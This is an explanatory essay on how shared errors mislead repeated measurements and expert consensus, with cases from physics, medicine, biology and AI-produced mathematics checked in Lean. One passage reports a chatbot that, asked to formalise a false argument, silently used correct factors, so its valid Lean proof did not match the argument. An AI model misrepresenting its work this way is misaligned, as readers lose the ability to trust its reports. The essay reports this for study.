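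Research on breastfeeding illustrates this kind of comparison. In Britain, breastfed children tend to be leaner and to score higher on intelligence tests. But better-off mothers there are more likely to breastfeed, so wealth or education could explain both patterns. More studies of British children could easily have repeated the error, as studies of hormone therapy after the menopause did.

Researchers therefore looked at children in Pelotas, a Brazilian city where better-off mothers were hardly more likely to breastfeed. Breastfed children there also scored higher on intelligence tests, but they weren't leaner. In a trial in Belarus with about 17,000 mothers and babies, researchers randomly chose which hospitals would promote breastfeeding. At age six, children from those hospitals had higher test scores than the others but were no leaner.

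The difference in weight was therefore probably due to family background, which could produce it in Britain but not in the other two studies. The difference in test scores is harder to dismiss. The doctors who tested the Belarusian children knew which hospitals had promoted breastfeeding, and this may have raised the scores, but it can't explain the Brazilian result. But when researchers tested the Belarusian children again at 16, they found only a small advantage in verbal ability and little advantage overall.

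## How do experiments and instruments share errors?

If the doctors in Belarus marked some children generously because they knew which hospitals had promoted breastfeeding, testing more children would only have measured the inflated difference more precisely. In general, suppose n measurements each have their own random error, with variance σ_R², and all share one systematic error, with variance σ_S² (the average square of that error across instruments of the same kind). Then

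variance of the mean = σ_R²/n + σ_S²

which is another form of the formula for correlated reports.

For example, a chemist weighs a sample on a scale whose readings scatter by 5 mg and whose calibration is typically off by 2 mg. One weighing has a typical error of √(25 + 4), or 5.4 mg. The average of a hundred weighings has an error of √(0.25 + 4), or 2.06 mg, and more weighings on the same scale can't bring it below 2 mg. If the chemist divides the hundred weighings among four scales with independent calibrations, the error falls to √(0.25 + 4/4), or 1.1 mg.

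Four scales help less if they were all calibrated with the same reference weight. Suppose 1.2 mg of the typical 2 mg calibration error comes from that weight and the rest from the individual scale. The error with four scales is then 1.5 mg, and adding more scales calibrated with that weight cannot bring it below 1.2 mg.

### How often stated uncertainties miss

The chemist can estimate the scatter from the readings but has to judge the calibration error in some other way. To test how good such judgements are, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, took old measurements and recommended values of constants such as the speed of light, and compared their stated uncertainties with their distance from later, more accurate values. If the uncertainties were right and the errors followed a normal distribution, about 32% of values should miss by more than one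 standard uncertainty and 5% by more than two. The actual errors were consistently larger than the stated uncertainties implied. For example, measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 km/s below the modern one.

Bailey's much larger study, *Not Normal* (2016), used 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities to examine how often two measurements of the same quantity differed by more than their combined uncertainty could explain. This method did not require later values for comparison.

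| Type of measurement | Differ by more than 2 combined uncertainties | Differ by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical trials | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

These figures include only errors that differ between measurements. If two laboratories make the same error, it cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, so the true errors may be larger still. There is some sign of this in physics, where Bailey found that measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart. Physicists working at the same time may share methods or be influenced by what they expect to find.

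### The electron's charge after Millikan

In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, Richard Feynman tells a well-known story about how expectations affect measurements. Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops move through air, but his value was slightly too low because he used the wrong viscosity for air. According to Feynman, later published values rose a little at a time until they reached the right number, because physicists looked harder for mistakes when their results were far above Millikan's than when they were close.

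Millikan's 1913 value for the electron's charge had an error bar of 0.2%, according to the American Physical Society (APS), but the modern value is 0.6% higher. The calculated charge varies with the viscosity of air to the power 3/2, so a viscosity 0.4% too low makes every oil drop's charge about 0.6% too low, and measuring more drops doesn't reduce that error.

The slow climb is harder to find. *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists 17 values published from 1913 to 1951, several of them from reviews. These are some of them, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value is 1.6022.

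| Year | Method | Value | Distance from the modern value, in stated uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Oil drop (Millikan) | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 | 3.4 below |
| 1928 | X-ray | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 | 4.3 below |
| 1929 | X-ray | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 | 0.7 below |
| 1931 | X-ray | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 | 0.9 above |
| 1935 | X-ray | 1.60230 ± 0.00017 | 0.7 above |
| 1936 | Oil drop | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 | 6.4 below |
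| 1951 | Review | 1.601850 ± 0.000023 | 14 below |

Measured values of the electron's charge stayed near Millikan's until the late 1920s and had overshot the modern value by 1931. This looks more like a jump caused by a new method than a series of cautious steps. An oil-drop experiment in 1936 gave a value further from the modern one than Millikan's.

The best evidence for Feynman's version is the X-ray value from 1928. It came from a quite different method, yet it was within 0.03% of Millikan's value, and both were 0.6% too low. This could be a coincidence, or the experimenter could have stopped looking for errors after getting the expected answer. We can't tell which from the published values, because they don't include the results people discarded.

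The list supports Henrion and Fischhoff more clearly. Six of the 17 values miss by more than three times their stated uncertainty, which should happen to about one value in 370. The values aren't independent (two are Millikan's own), but the largest miss, in 1951, came from a careful review of all the available evidence.

### Contaminated swabs

Police in Germany, Austria and France found the same woman's DNA at the scenes of about 40 crimes, from restaurant break-ins to the shooting of a policewoman in Heilbronn in 2007. German newspapers called her the phantom killer. In March 2009, officials announced that the DNA belonged to an innocent employee of a packaging company involved in producing the cotton swabs police used to collect evidence (Lawrence Journal-World, *‘Phantom killer’ was actually DNA mix-up*).

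The laboratories had identified her DNA correctly, but as a lawyer told Time, DNA at a crime scene doesn't show how it got there. *16 Years of Following False Clues*, published by Germany's national metrology institute (PTB), reports that the swabs were only partly sterile and unsuitable for DNA work. Even full sterilisation can kill bacteria without removing DNA. The supplier insisted that the swabs were clean and, The Local reported, pointed to its quality certificates.

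Each new match probably seemed to strengthen the case. But contaminated swabs would produce further matches just as readily as a travelling criminal would, so investigators couldn't use the matches to tell which explanation was right. They could use a sample from a male asylum seeker, because they already knew his sex and could check the result against it. According to IFLScience, his sample also contained the woman's DNA, which was absent when investigators tested again.

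According to PTB, which relies on press reports, the error wasted nearly 20,000 working hours and about 25 million euros, and delayed solving the crimes. Testing unused swabs might have revealed the problem much sooner, but if contamination was rare, the police would have had to test many. If one swab in a hundred carried the woman's DNA, they would have needed to test about 300 for a 95% chance of finding a contaminated one.

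### Mislabelled cells

Biologists grow lines of human cells in the laboratory for decades and share them with one another. The first such line, HeLa, came from a cervical tumour removed from Henrietta Lacks in 1951. HeLa cells grow so vigorously that a few strays can take over another culture while its label stays the same. In 1967 Stanley Gartler showed that HeLa cells had replaced 18 supposedly different lines, according to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*.

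In *The ghosts of HeLa*, Horbach and Halffman (2017) estimated how far the problem had spread by searching for papers that used any of 451 misidentified cell lines with no known genuine stock. They found 32,755, which other papers had cited about half a million times. Up to a tenth of the 32,755 may be false hits, but Horbach and Halffman consider the total conservative because they left out lines whose names were hard to search for. The total is a little under 0.8% of all research papers on cells.

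Many of the results may still be sound, since some experiments need only a human cell of any kind. But shared material can make a check worthless. In 2001 biologists found that ALVA-31, supposedly a distinct line of prostate cancer cells, was identical to another line called PC-3. One research team had repeated an ALVA-31 experiment in PC-3 to make sure that the result wasn't peculiar to one type of cell, but it had tested the same cells both times.

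*Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification* examined six cell lines widely used to study one rare cancer of the glands and found that none came from that cancer. Three were HeLa, one was bladder cancer, and the other two came from a mouse and a rat. Repeating an experiment in a third or fourth line therefore might not have corrected the error.

A genetic profile reveals the mistake, but publishing the mistake doesn't stop people from using the cells. Horbach and Halffman found 22 papers on ALVA-31 published after the mistake was exposed. Twenty used the line, and only two mentioned the misidentification. The number of papers on misidentified lines of nasopharyngeal cancer, a cancer of the upper throat, also kept rising after the contamination became known, according to *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines*. Nobody knows the full extent of the harm, but researchers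 have based grants, patents and even drug trials on the wrong cells.

### Neutrinos that seemed too fast

The OPERA team timed neutrinos over the 730 km from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. In 2011 they reported that more than 15,000 neutrinos had arrived about 58 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. With so many neutrinos, the random uncertainty was only about 8 nanoseconds.

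OPERA then repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses. This tested whether the team had correctly matched neutrinos to the protons that produced them (CERN, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, 2011). The test needed about 20 neutrinos, which also seemed to arrive early.

The main cause was a badly connected optical fibre that carried a GPS time signal 8.3 km to OPERA's underground clock. Too little light got through, so the electronics registered each pulse late and the clock ran 73 nanoseconds behind. It therefore gave neutrinos time stamps that were too early. A second fault, an oscillator that ran slightly fast, partly offset the first. The final version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) corrects for both faults. It reports an early arrival of 6.5 nanoseconds, with random and systematic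 uncertainties of 7 to 8 nanoseconds each, which is consistent with the speed of light.

The team had measured the fibre's delay in 2006 and again in 2007 by a different method. The results agreed and were correct at the time. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, worked out when the delay had changed. They compared the times at which 306 muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, passed through OPERA and then through LVD, another detector about 160 metres away. The time difference between the detectors shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011.

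Meanwhile, a third detector called ICARUS had timed seven neutrinos from the same beam. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, found that they arrived 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with uncertainties of 4.9 nanoseconds (random) and 9 nanoseconds (systematic). Because ICARUS had calibrated its own fibre, its seven neutrinos were better evidence about OPERA's fibre than OPERA's 15,000 were.

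By June 2012, four experiments at Gran Sasso had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light. The error had taken up about nine months of work by several research groups, which is little compared with the harm caused by the swabs or the cells. OPERA's result contradicted a very well-tested theory, so physicists suspected a mistake and looked for it. A 58-nanosecond error in the direction they expected might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

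### What a replication has to change

Each check on OPERA tested for a different error, depending on what it changed.

| Check | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA with short pulses | Length of the pulses | Detector, fibre, clock, GPS link and distance survey | Neutrinos still early |
| ICARUS | Detector and fibre calibration | Beam, GPS link and most of the distance survey | Consistent with light |
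| Muons through OPERA and LVD | Particles and route | OPERA's fibre and clock | OPERA's timing had shifted |

CERN described ICARUS's timing as independent of OPERA's, but ICARUS used the GPS link that OPERA and CERN had installed, so an error in that link would have affected both experiments. The muon test did not depend on the link or on the distance to CERN.

To test for a particular error, a replication has to change whatever might be causing it. A second laboratory that follows the same protocol with its own staff can detect a mistake made by the first, but will repeat any flaw in the protocol. If a supplier has mislabelled its cells, new samples of them from that supplier will be mislabelled too. Running the original analysis program on new data repeats any bug in the program, so testing for bugs requires a new program written from the published description, though this won't reveal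 an error in the description itself.

Calculations can carry an error in the same way. The recommended value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, moved by 6.5 standard uncertainties between 2006 and 2010. Bailey's *Not Normal* attributes this to a mistake in the theory physicists used to derive the constant from measurements of the electron's magnetism. Repeating those measurements would have reproduced the error, because it came from the calculation.

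Changing everything at once also has a disadvantage, because if the results disagree, nobody knows which is wrong or why. ICARUS alone couldn't have shown that OPERA's fibre was at fault. In 1996 PTB published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and its researchers needed eight years to trace the cause to a wrong assumption about part of their apparatus. Sometimes nobody finds the cause. After an American measurement of Planck's constant disagreed with others, a new team checked every component and still couldn't explain the discrepancy.

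### Blinding, calibration and comparison

Blind analysis is a remedy for the behaviour Feynman described. Researchers hide their result from themselves, for example by having someone add a secret number to it, until they have decided which data to keep and which corrections to make. This keeps them from looking harder for mistakes when they dislike the result.

The evidence that blinding changes results is mostly indirect. Participants in comparisons between laboratories usually don't know the expected value or one another's results, and Bailey found far more large disagreements in these comparisons than in particle physics. That would be expected if knowing the answer makes published results agree too well, but the two groups measure very different things, so this evidence is only suggestive. Blinding also can't correct faulty equipment, such as the fibre that delayed OPERA's clock.

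Calibration can catch such faults if the standard doesn't share them and somebody repeats the calibration. NIST, the American standards institute, measured several radioactive half-lives that disagreed with other laboratories' values. Its researchers found that a ring holding the samples in position had been slipping for 35 years. Such a slow drift would have been hard to notice if they compared their readings only with earlier ones from the same apparatus.

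For cell lines, the independent standard is a database of genetic profiles. *Cell line authentication* (2022) describes a journal that checked 4,138 human cell lines in 747 manuscripts before sending them to reviewers. The journal found that 216 lines (5.2%) were misidentified, and HeLa was the most common contaminant. Many laboratories don't perform this check until a journal requires it, and about 65% of the manuscripts had arrived without valid proof of identity.

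An interlaboratory comparison gives many laboratories the same item to measure. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, had already drawn attention to laboratories whose results differed by far more than their stated errors. The size of the excess gives an estimate of the error that the laboratories overlooked, sometimes called dark uncertainty:

unexplained variance = observed variance between laboratories − variance expected from their stated uncertainties

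If each laboratory states an uncertainty of 1 unit but their results have a standard deviation of 3, the unexplained part of the spread is √(9 − 1), or 2.8 units. The average of ten laboratories then has an uncertainty of about 0.95, three times the value calculated from their stated uncertainties.

Bailey cites an analysis by Thompson and Ellison of 28 official comparisons in chemistry. In six of them, the results spread more than five times as widely as the laboratories' uncertainties implied. Skill in one kind of measurement doesn't guarantee skill in another. Six leading national laboratories rarely disagreed badly about quantities such as length and mass, but had many large disagreements in chemical analysis, such as measuring the mercury in salmon.

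If all the laboratories use the same faulty reference material, their results may agree perfectly, which would make the estimate of unexplained error zero.

### The muon's magnetism

In June 2025 the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab announced its final measurement of the muon's magnetism, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. To keep the analysis blind, people outside the collaboration had changed the frequency of the experiment's clock by a secret amount, which they revealed only when the analysts had finished.

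Fermilab's result agreed with an earlier one from Brookhaven, but Fermilab had reused Brookhaven's large ring-shaped magnet. The team adjusted the magnet and remeasured its field, which removed many possible shared errors, though perhaps not all. A planned experiment in Japan will use a much smaller magnet and a different kind of muon beam.

The main dispute is about what the value should be. An international group of theorists published a prediction in 2020 and revised it in 2025. The combined value from the two experiments exceeds the 2020 prediction by 261 units in the eleventh decimal place, with an uncertainty of about 45. It exceeds the 2025 prediction by only 38, with an uncertainty of about 64. Most of the gap disappeared because the theorists changed how they calculated the contribution from particles such as pions.

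For the 2020 prediction, the theorists derived that contribution from measurements of how often colliding electrons and positrons produce such particles. A newer experiment in Novosibirsk then found a higher rate than earlier experiments had, and the difference was much larger than the stated uncertainties allow. For the 2025 prediction, the theorists used supercomputer calculations instead, and they had no agreed explanation for the conflict between the collision experiments. Other groups are now reanalysing old collision data and collecting more. Physicists have also proposed MUonE, an experiment at CERN that would measure the disputed contribution by scattering muons off electrons, without relying on the electron-positron data.

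## What evidence has overturned a wrong scientific consensus?

Physicists don't yet know which of the conflicting muon results is wrong. Older disputes have been settled, so we can ask why so many experts made the same mistake and what changed their minds.

### Fixed continents

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to coastlines, fossils and rock formations that match across the Atlantic. Most geologists, especially in the United States, thought the continents had always been where they are now, and explained the matching fossils by land bridges that had since disappeared.

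In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes disputes the popular explanation that geologists rejected drift because Wegener had no mechanism for it. By the end of the 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested that slow currents in the hot rock below could carry continents along, and geologists had accepted the ice ages before anyone could explain them. Oreskes puts more weight on the shared attitudes and methods American geologists had learned, including a distrust of grand theories and a model of the Earth's crust that left little room for drift. Geologists in the southern hemisphere, where much of the matching rock is, were often more sympathetic.

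The new evidence came from magnetism. When lava cools, its iron minerals record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which dips more steeply towards the poles:

tan(dip) = 2 × tan(latitude)

A rock with a recorded magnetic dip of 49° formed at a latitude of about 30°, wherever it is today. In the 1950s, physicists in Britain used rocks of different ages to trace the apparent path of the magnetic pole. European and North American rocks gave two different paths, which roughly coincided if the continents were moved together to close the Atlantic. Many geologists still doubted the method, since rocks can be remagnetised and the ancient field might have had a different shape.

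The sea floor provided a second test. Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses, and in 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews suggested that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges, records the field and moves away on both sides. (Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but journals rejected his paper.) If so, the magnetic stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other. Floor moving away at 4 cm a year would form a stripe about 31 km wide on each side in the 780,000 years since the last reversal. In 1966 researchers published a survey of a Pacific ridge with almost perfectly symmetrical stripes. The stripes' widths matched the reversal dates that other researchers had worked out from lava on land. Most geologists accepted drift within a few years, more than half a century after Wegener proposed it but only about ten years after the first magnetic evidence.

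### Stomach ulcers

Until the 1980s most doctors blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, often made worse by stress. Drugs that reduce acid healed ulcers, which seemed to confirm the theory. But the drugs would have helped regardless of what caused the ulcers, and the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking them.

Doctors also thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. A few had reported seeing bacteria there, but in 1954 the American physician Eddy Palmer found none in samples from more than 1,100 patients, probably because his stain showed the bacteria poorly. Examining another thousand patients with the same stain would have given the same result.

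Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, saw curved bacteria in stomach samples in 1979 and used a silver stain to see them more clearly. In 1982 he and Barry Marshall grew them in the laboratory. Their 1984 paper reported the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 of their patients with duodenal ulcers.

*The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's letters about the bacteria in 1983 and their paper in 1984, the year Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria. *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?* (Atwood, 2004) shows that other researchers took up the question quickly, contrary to the popular story that the profession ignored the two men until Marshall's experiment. Marshall did meet resistance, and an Australian conference rejected his report in 1983. But the doubters had a good reason to wait, because many people carry the bacteria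 and never get an ulcer. Marshall's experiment didn't settle the matter either, because it gave him an inflamed stomach, not an ulcer.

Trials of antibiotics settled whether bacteria cause ulcers. In a 1993 Austrian trial of 104 patients, ulcers returned within a year in 86% of those who took only an acid-reducing drug and in 8% of those who also took antibiotics. In 1994, ten years after the Perth paper, an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

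John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, better fits the story of a neglected pioneer. He began giving ulcer patients antibiotics in 1958 and reported great success, but a medical journal rejected his paper and the authorities fined him. He had no controlled trial and hadn't identified a bacterium, so other doctors had only his own reports as evidence.

### Hormones and heart disease

By the 1990s, dozens of observational studies had found less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause. A 1991 review put the reduction at almost half. Many doctors prescribed hormones partly to protect the heart.

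The women in these studies had chosen to take hormones, and they tended to be wealthier, healthier and more careful about following medical advice. A Californian study had found signs of this in 1987. Hormone users were less likely to die of heart disease, but they were also less likely to die by accident, suicide or homicide, which hormones could not plausibly prevent.

In a randomised trial, chance decides which women take hormones. In 1998 a trial of 2,763 women who already had heart disease found no overall benefit from them. The much larger Women's Health Initiative then gave 16,608 mostly healthy women either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the study in 2002 because the harms outweighed the benefits. Each year, there were about seven more heart attacks and coronary deaths per 10,000 women taking hormones than per 10,000 taking the placebo.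 That increase is small, and a separate trial of oestrogen alone found no clear effect on the heart, but neither trial found anything close to the reduction of almost half reported in studies where women chose whether to take hormones. American prescriptions fell from about 90 million a year to a projected 57 million in 2003.

Wealth and health are only part of the explanation. Most of the observational studies had compared women already taking hormones with women who weren't, so they tended to miss heart attacks that happened soon after treatment began. *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (Hernán et al., 2008) reanalyzed the largest of these studies, following women from the time they started hormones. Much of the conflict with the trial disappeared once the analysis also accounted for time since menopause. The old data could have given a better answer, but researchers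 looked for this flaw only after the trial had contradicted them.

### Forty-eight chromosomes

From the 1920s to 1956, biologists taught that human cells have 48 chromosomes. The figure came mainly from Theophilus Painter, an American zoologist who studied thin slices of testicle. The chromosomes in such slices lie in a heap, and the blade cuts some of them, so the count depends on how the observer interprets the overlaps and fragments. Painter wrote in 1921 that his clearest cells seemed to show 46, but he settled on 48 in 1923. Several other laboratories then also counted 48.

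Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan studied human chromosomes in lung cells from embryos instead of in tissue slices. They treated the cells with a drug that stops division when the chromosomes are easiest to see, and with a dilute salt solution that makes cells swell and the chromosomes spread apart. They counted 46 chromosomes in nearly all of more than 250 cells. Two British researchers confirmed the number in testicle cells in 1956, and biologists abandoned the old figure of 48 within a few years.

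Better preparations weren't enough. T. C. Hsu, who had discovered the value of the dilute solution in 1952, still reported 48. Tjio and Levan mention colleagues who had repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes in embryonic liver cells and stopped the work because they couldn't find the other two. Those colleagues treated a correct result as a sign of error, much as Feynman thought Millikan's successors had. In *From 48 to 46* (1974), the historian Malcolm Kottler blames preconception as well as technique.

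### Multiplication in fewer than n log n steps

The fifth belief concerned the number of steps a computer needs to multiply two n-digit numbers. The school method multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps. Around 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that nothing could do substantially better, and a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, disproved this within about a week. For 12 × 34, as Scientific American explains, the school method needs four small products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's needs only three, because the two middle ones are needed only as a sum:

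(1 + 2) × (3 + 4) − 1 × 3 − 2 × 4 = 10, which equals 1 × 4 + 2 × 3

Repeating this trick on ever smaller pieces reduces n² to about n^1.58.

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two n-digit binary numbers in close to n log n steps, and conjectured that n log n was attainable. For numbers a million digits long, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of the trillion the schoolbook method takes, ignoring constant factors. Harvey and van der Hoeven reached n log n in 2021, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Most specialists believed that no method could beat n log n.

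Nobody had proved that n log n steps were necessary. The belief rested on half a century of methods that came successively closer to n log n without passing it. But those methods weren't independent, because they relied on the same tool, the Fourier transform, which itself seemed to need n log n steps. Every proof that the transform needs that many assumed some restriction. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes one from 1973 that allowed no constant larger than one in the calculation.

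On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers written by an unreleased model. One of them gives an algorithm that multiplies two n-bit numbers in about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε was 2^−182 in the first version. Even for numbers with as many binary digits as there are atoms in the observable universe, this saves less than one part in 10^54, so the algorithm matters only in theory, but it matters a lot there. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day that it broke "a barrier that had stood since the 1960s" (*The Mathocalypse* (2026)). Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, noted that this result, unlike most others in the release, had not been expected to be true.

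Harvey was unusually well placed to judge the proof because the new algorithm builds on the one he had published with van der Hoeven. After two weeks of hard work, he understood only a small part of the argument. He called the result plausible, largely because of long discussions with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, which assessed the proof as correct. He also supposed that thousands of language models around the world had reached the same conclusion, or else "surely we would have heard by now". Repeated answers from similar models add little evidence, but anyone whose model found a real gap could have shown it to everyone, so the lack of such reports is some evidence that the proof is correct.

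He knew of no formal proof at the time, and said one would greatly increase his confidence, provided an expert had checked its definitions and main statement.

### What a formal check establishes

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It is non-testimonial evidence, because the result of the check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument. It establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to check whether that statement expresses what they meant.

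Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a two-line Lean statement meant to express Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean can then accept a proof of it. For example, a theorem about how many steps multiplication takes has to define a "step". If the definition let a machine multiply two whole numbers of any length in a single step, Lean would accept a worthless proof that multiplication takes fewer than n log n steps.

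Checking what a formal proof actually proves can take a long time. Xena describes a formal proof of a huge theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding the theorem's formal statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who had checked them all. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture open since 1960, but the code proves only one of its corollaries.

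The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows what a thorough check looks like. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Experts had vetted the statement in Lean's main mathematical library long before this proof existed. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Two separate tools then confirmed that it proves the library's statement.

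Lean's kernel could have a flaw, and Xena mentions one that came to light in 2026. Several checkers written by different people in different programming languages were therefore run on the proof file. This is triangulation applied to software, since a bug in one program is unlikely to recur in another. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran many of these checks with Claude Code, which is built on the same family of models that helped find the proof. This overlap is not worrying here because the results came from ordinary programs that anyone else can run, rather than from the models' own judgment.

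On 24 November, OpenAI followed its October paper with a stronger result on the Fourier transform. It proved that, in the standard theoretical model, about n times the square root of log n operations are both necessary and sufficient, apart from arbitrarily small powers of the logarithm. Maier reports that a blogger rebuilt the Lean proof within a day and also usefully tested the checker by submitting a deliberately altered theorem, which the software rejected. But the theorem counts only arithmetic operations and ignores the time spent moving data, which dominates on real computers, so it doesn't imply that phones will get faster. The formal proof also leaves out a consequence for multiplying polynomials, and it doesn't cover whole numbers.

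A correct formal proof doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER-STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, gave a chatbot a false argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, although the original expression is 1 there. Asked to turn this argument into a formal proof in Lean, the chatbot quietly used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They conclude that the Lean code can't be used to confirm the paper's argument, but they don't say that the paper is wrong.

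Papers without any formal proof are more exposed to error. OpenAI warned in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and it soon withdrew three of them over a sign error. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 others that needed repairs within days, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

### More of the same evidence, or a different method?

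| Belief | What its supporters had in common | What overturned it | From the new evidence to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continents are fixed | Training and standards of method | Magnetism of rocks and of the sea floor | Mid-1950s to late 1960s |
| Acid and stress cause ulcers | A supposedly sterile stomach, and stains that hid bacteria | Laboratory cultures, then trials of antibiotics | 1983 to 1994 |
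| Hormones protect the heart | Healthier users, and missed early heart attacks | Randomised trials | 1998 to about 2003 |
| Humans have 48 chromosomes | Sliced, overlapping chromosomes and an expected number | Swollen cells with separated chromosomes | 1956 to about 1960 |
| Multiplication needs n log n steps | The same Fourier methods, and proofs with restrictions | An explicit algorithm | Began in October 2026 |

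Scientists corrected the error in each of these cases by using a method that didn't depend on the same assumption as the original evidence. More fossils, stained samples, surveys of hormone users or sliced testicles would mostly have repeated the earlier findings, because the shared error would have affected them too.

A different method wasn't always enough to overturn a consensus. Many geologists remained unconvinced by magnetic evidence from rocks on land until the sea floor provided a test with different weaknesses, and Hsu had the right cell preparation but still counted the expected number of chromosomes. The old methods had also produced contrary clues, such as the count in Painter's clearest cells and the lower murder rate among hormone users. Researchers explained these away or didn't follow them up, since a few odd results count for little against many that agree, if one assumes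 the agreeing results are independent.

Multiplication differs from the other four because a single valid algorithm refutes the belief, however many earlier attempts failed. No algorithm could have refuted the related belief that two n-by-n grids of numbers can be multiplied in barely more than n² steps. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls his colleagues' "extreme confidence" in this belief. OpenAI's October release included a method that takes about n^(9/4) steps, and in November OpenAI overturned the belief by proving that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

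More evidence of the same kind can correct a consensus when the original error was random. If a medical practice rests on two small trials that showed a benefit by chance, a large trial of the same design may well overturn it. People seldom cite such cases, perhaps because they are less interesting.

### How often does a consensus fail?

These five beliefs are famous because they were wrong, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. To estimate that, we need a list of beliefs that somebody chose to test before knowing the results.

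Medicine comes closest to having a systematic count of overturned consensus. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed every original article published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested one that doctors already used. In 146 of the 363 (40%), the established practice was no better, or was worse, than a simpler or older one. The practice held up in 138 (38%), and 79 (22%) were inconclusive.

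Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) found 396 reversals in just over 3,000 randomised trials from three leading journals, or 13%. This percentage has a different denominator from Prasad's. It is a share of all the trials, including the many that tested new treatments and so had no established practice to overturn. Dividing Prasad's 146 reversals by all 1,344 articles about medical practices gives a similar figure, 11%.

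The 40% is closer to what a patient wants to know, but it isn't the share of all medical practices that are wrong. Researchers tend to test practices that someone already doubts, not undisputed ones such as setting broken legs. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results. Suppose researchers test the most doubtful tenth of practices and 40% of those fail, while only 2% of the rest would. Then just under 6% of all practices are wrong. The 2% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Many of the overturned practices also never had strong evidence behind them, so their failure reveals more about medical habit than about well-tested theory.

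The OpenAI release is another sample that was not selected to show experts' mistakes. Harvey had the impression that most of its results matched what mathematicians expected. Aaronson's selection is more mixed. One result confirmed something "never in serious doubt", another proved a conjecture that many of his colleagues had doubted, and a third was the opposite of what most of them expected. Nobody seems to have recorded the experts' expectations for the whole set beforehand, so we can't calculate how often they were wrong. The release also covers only the 372 problems on which the model made progress, out of about 4,000 that it tried.

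### The pessimistic induction

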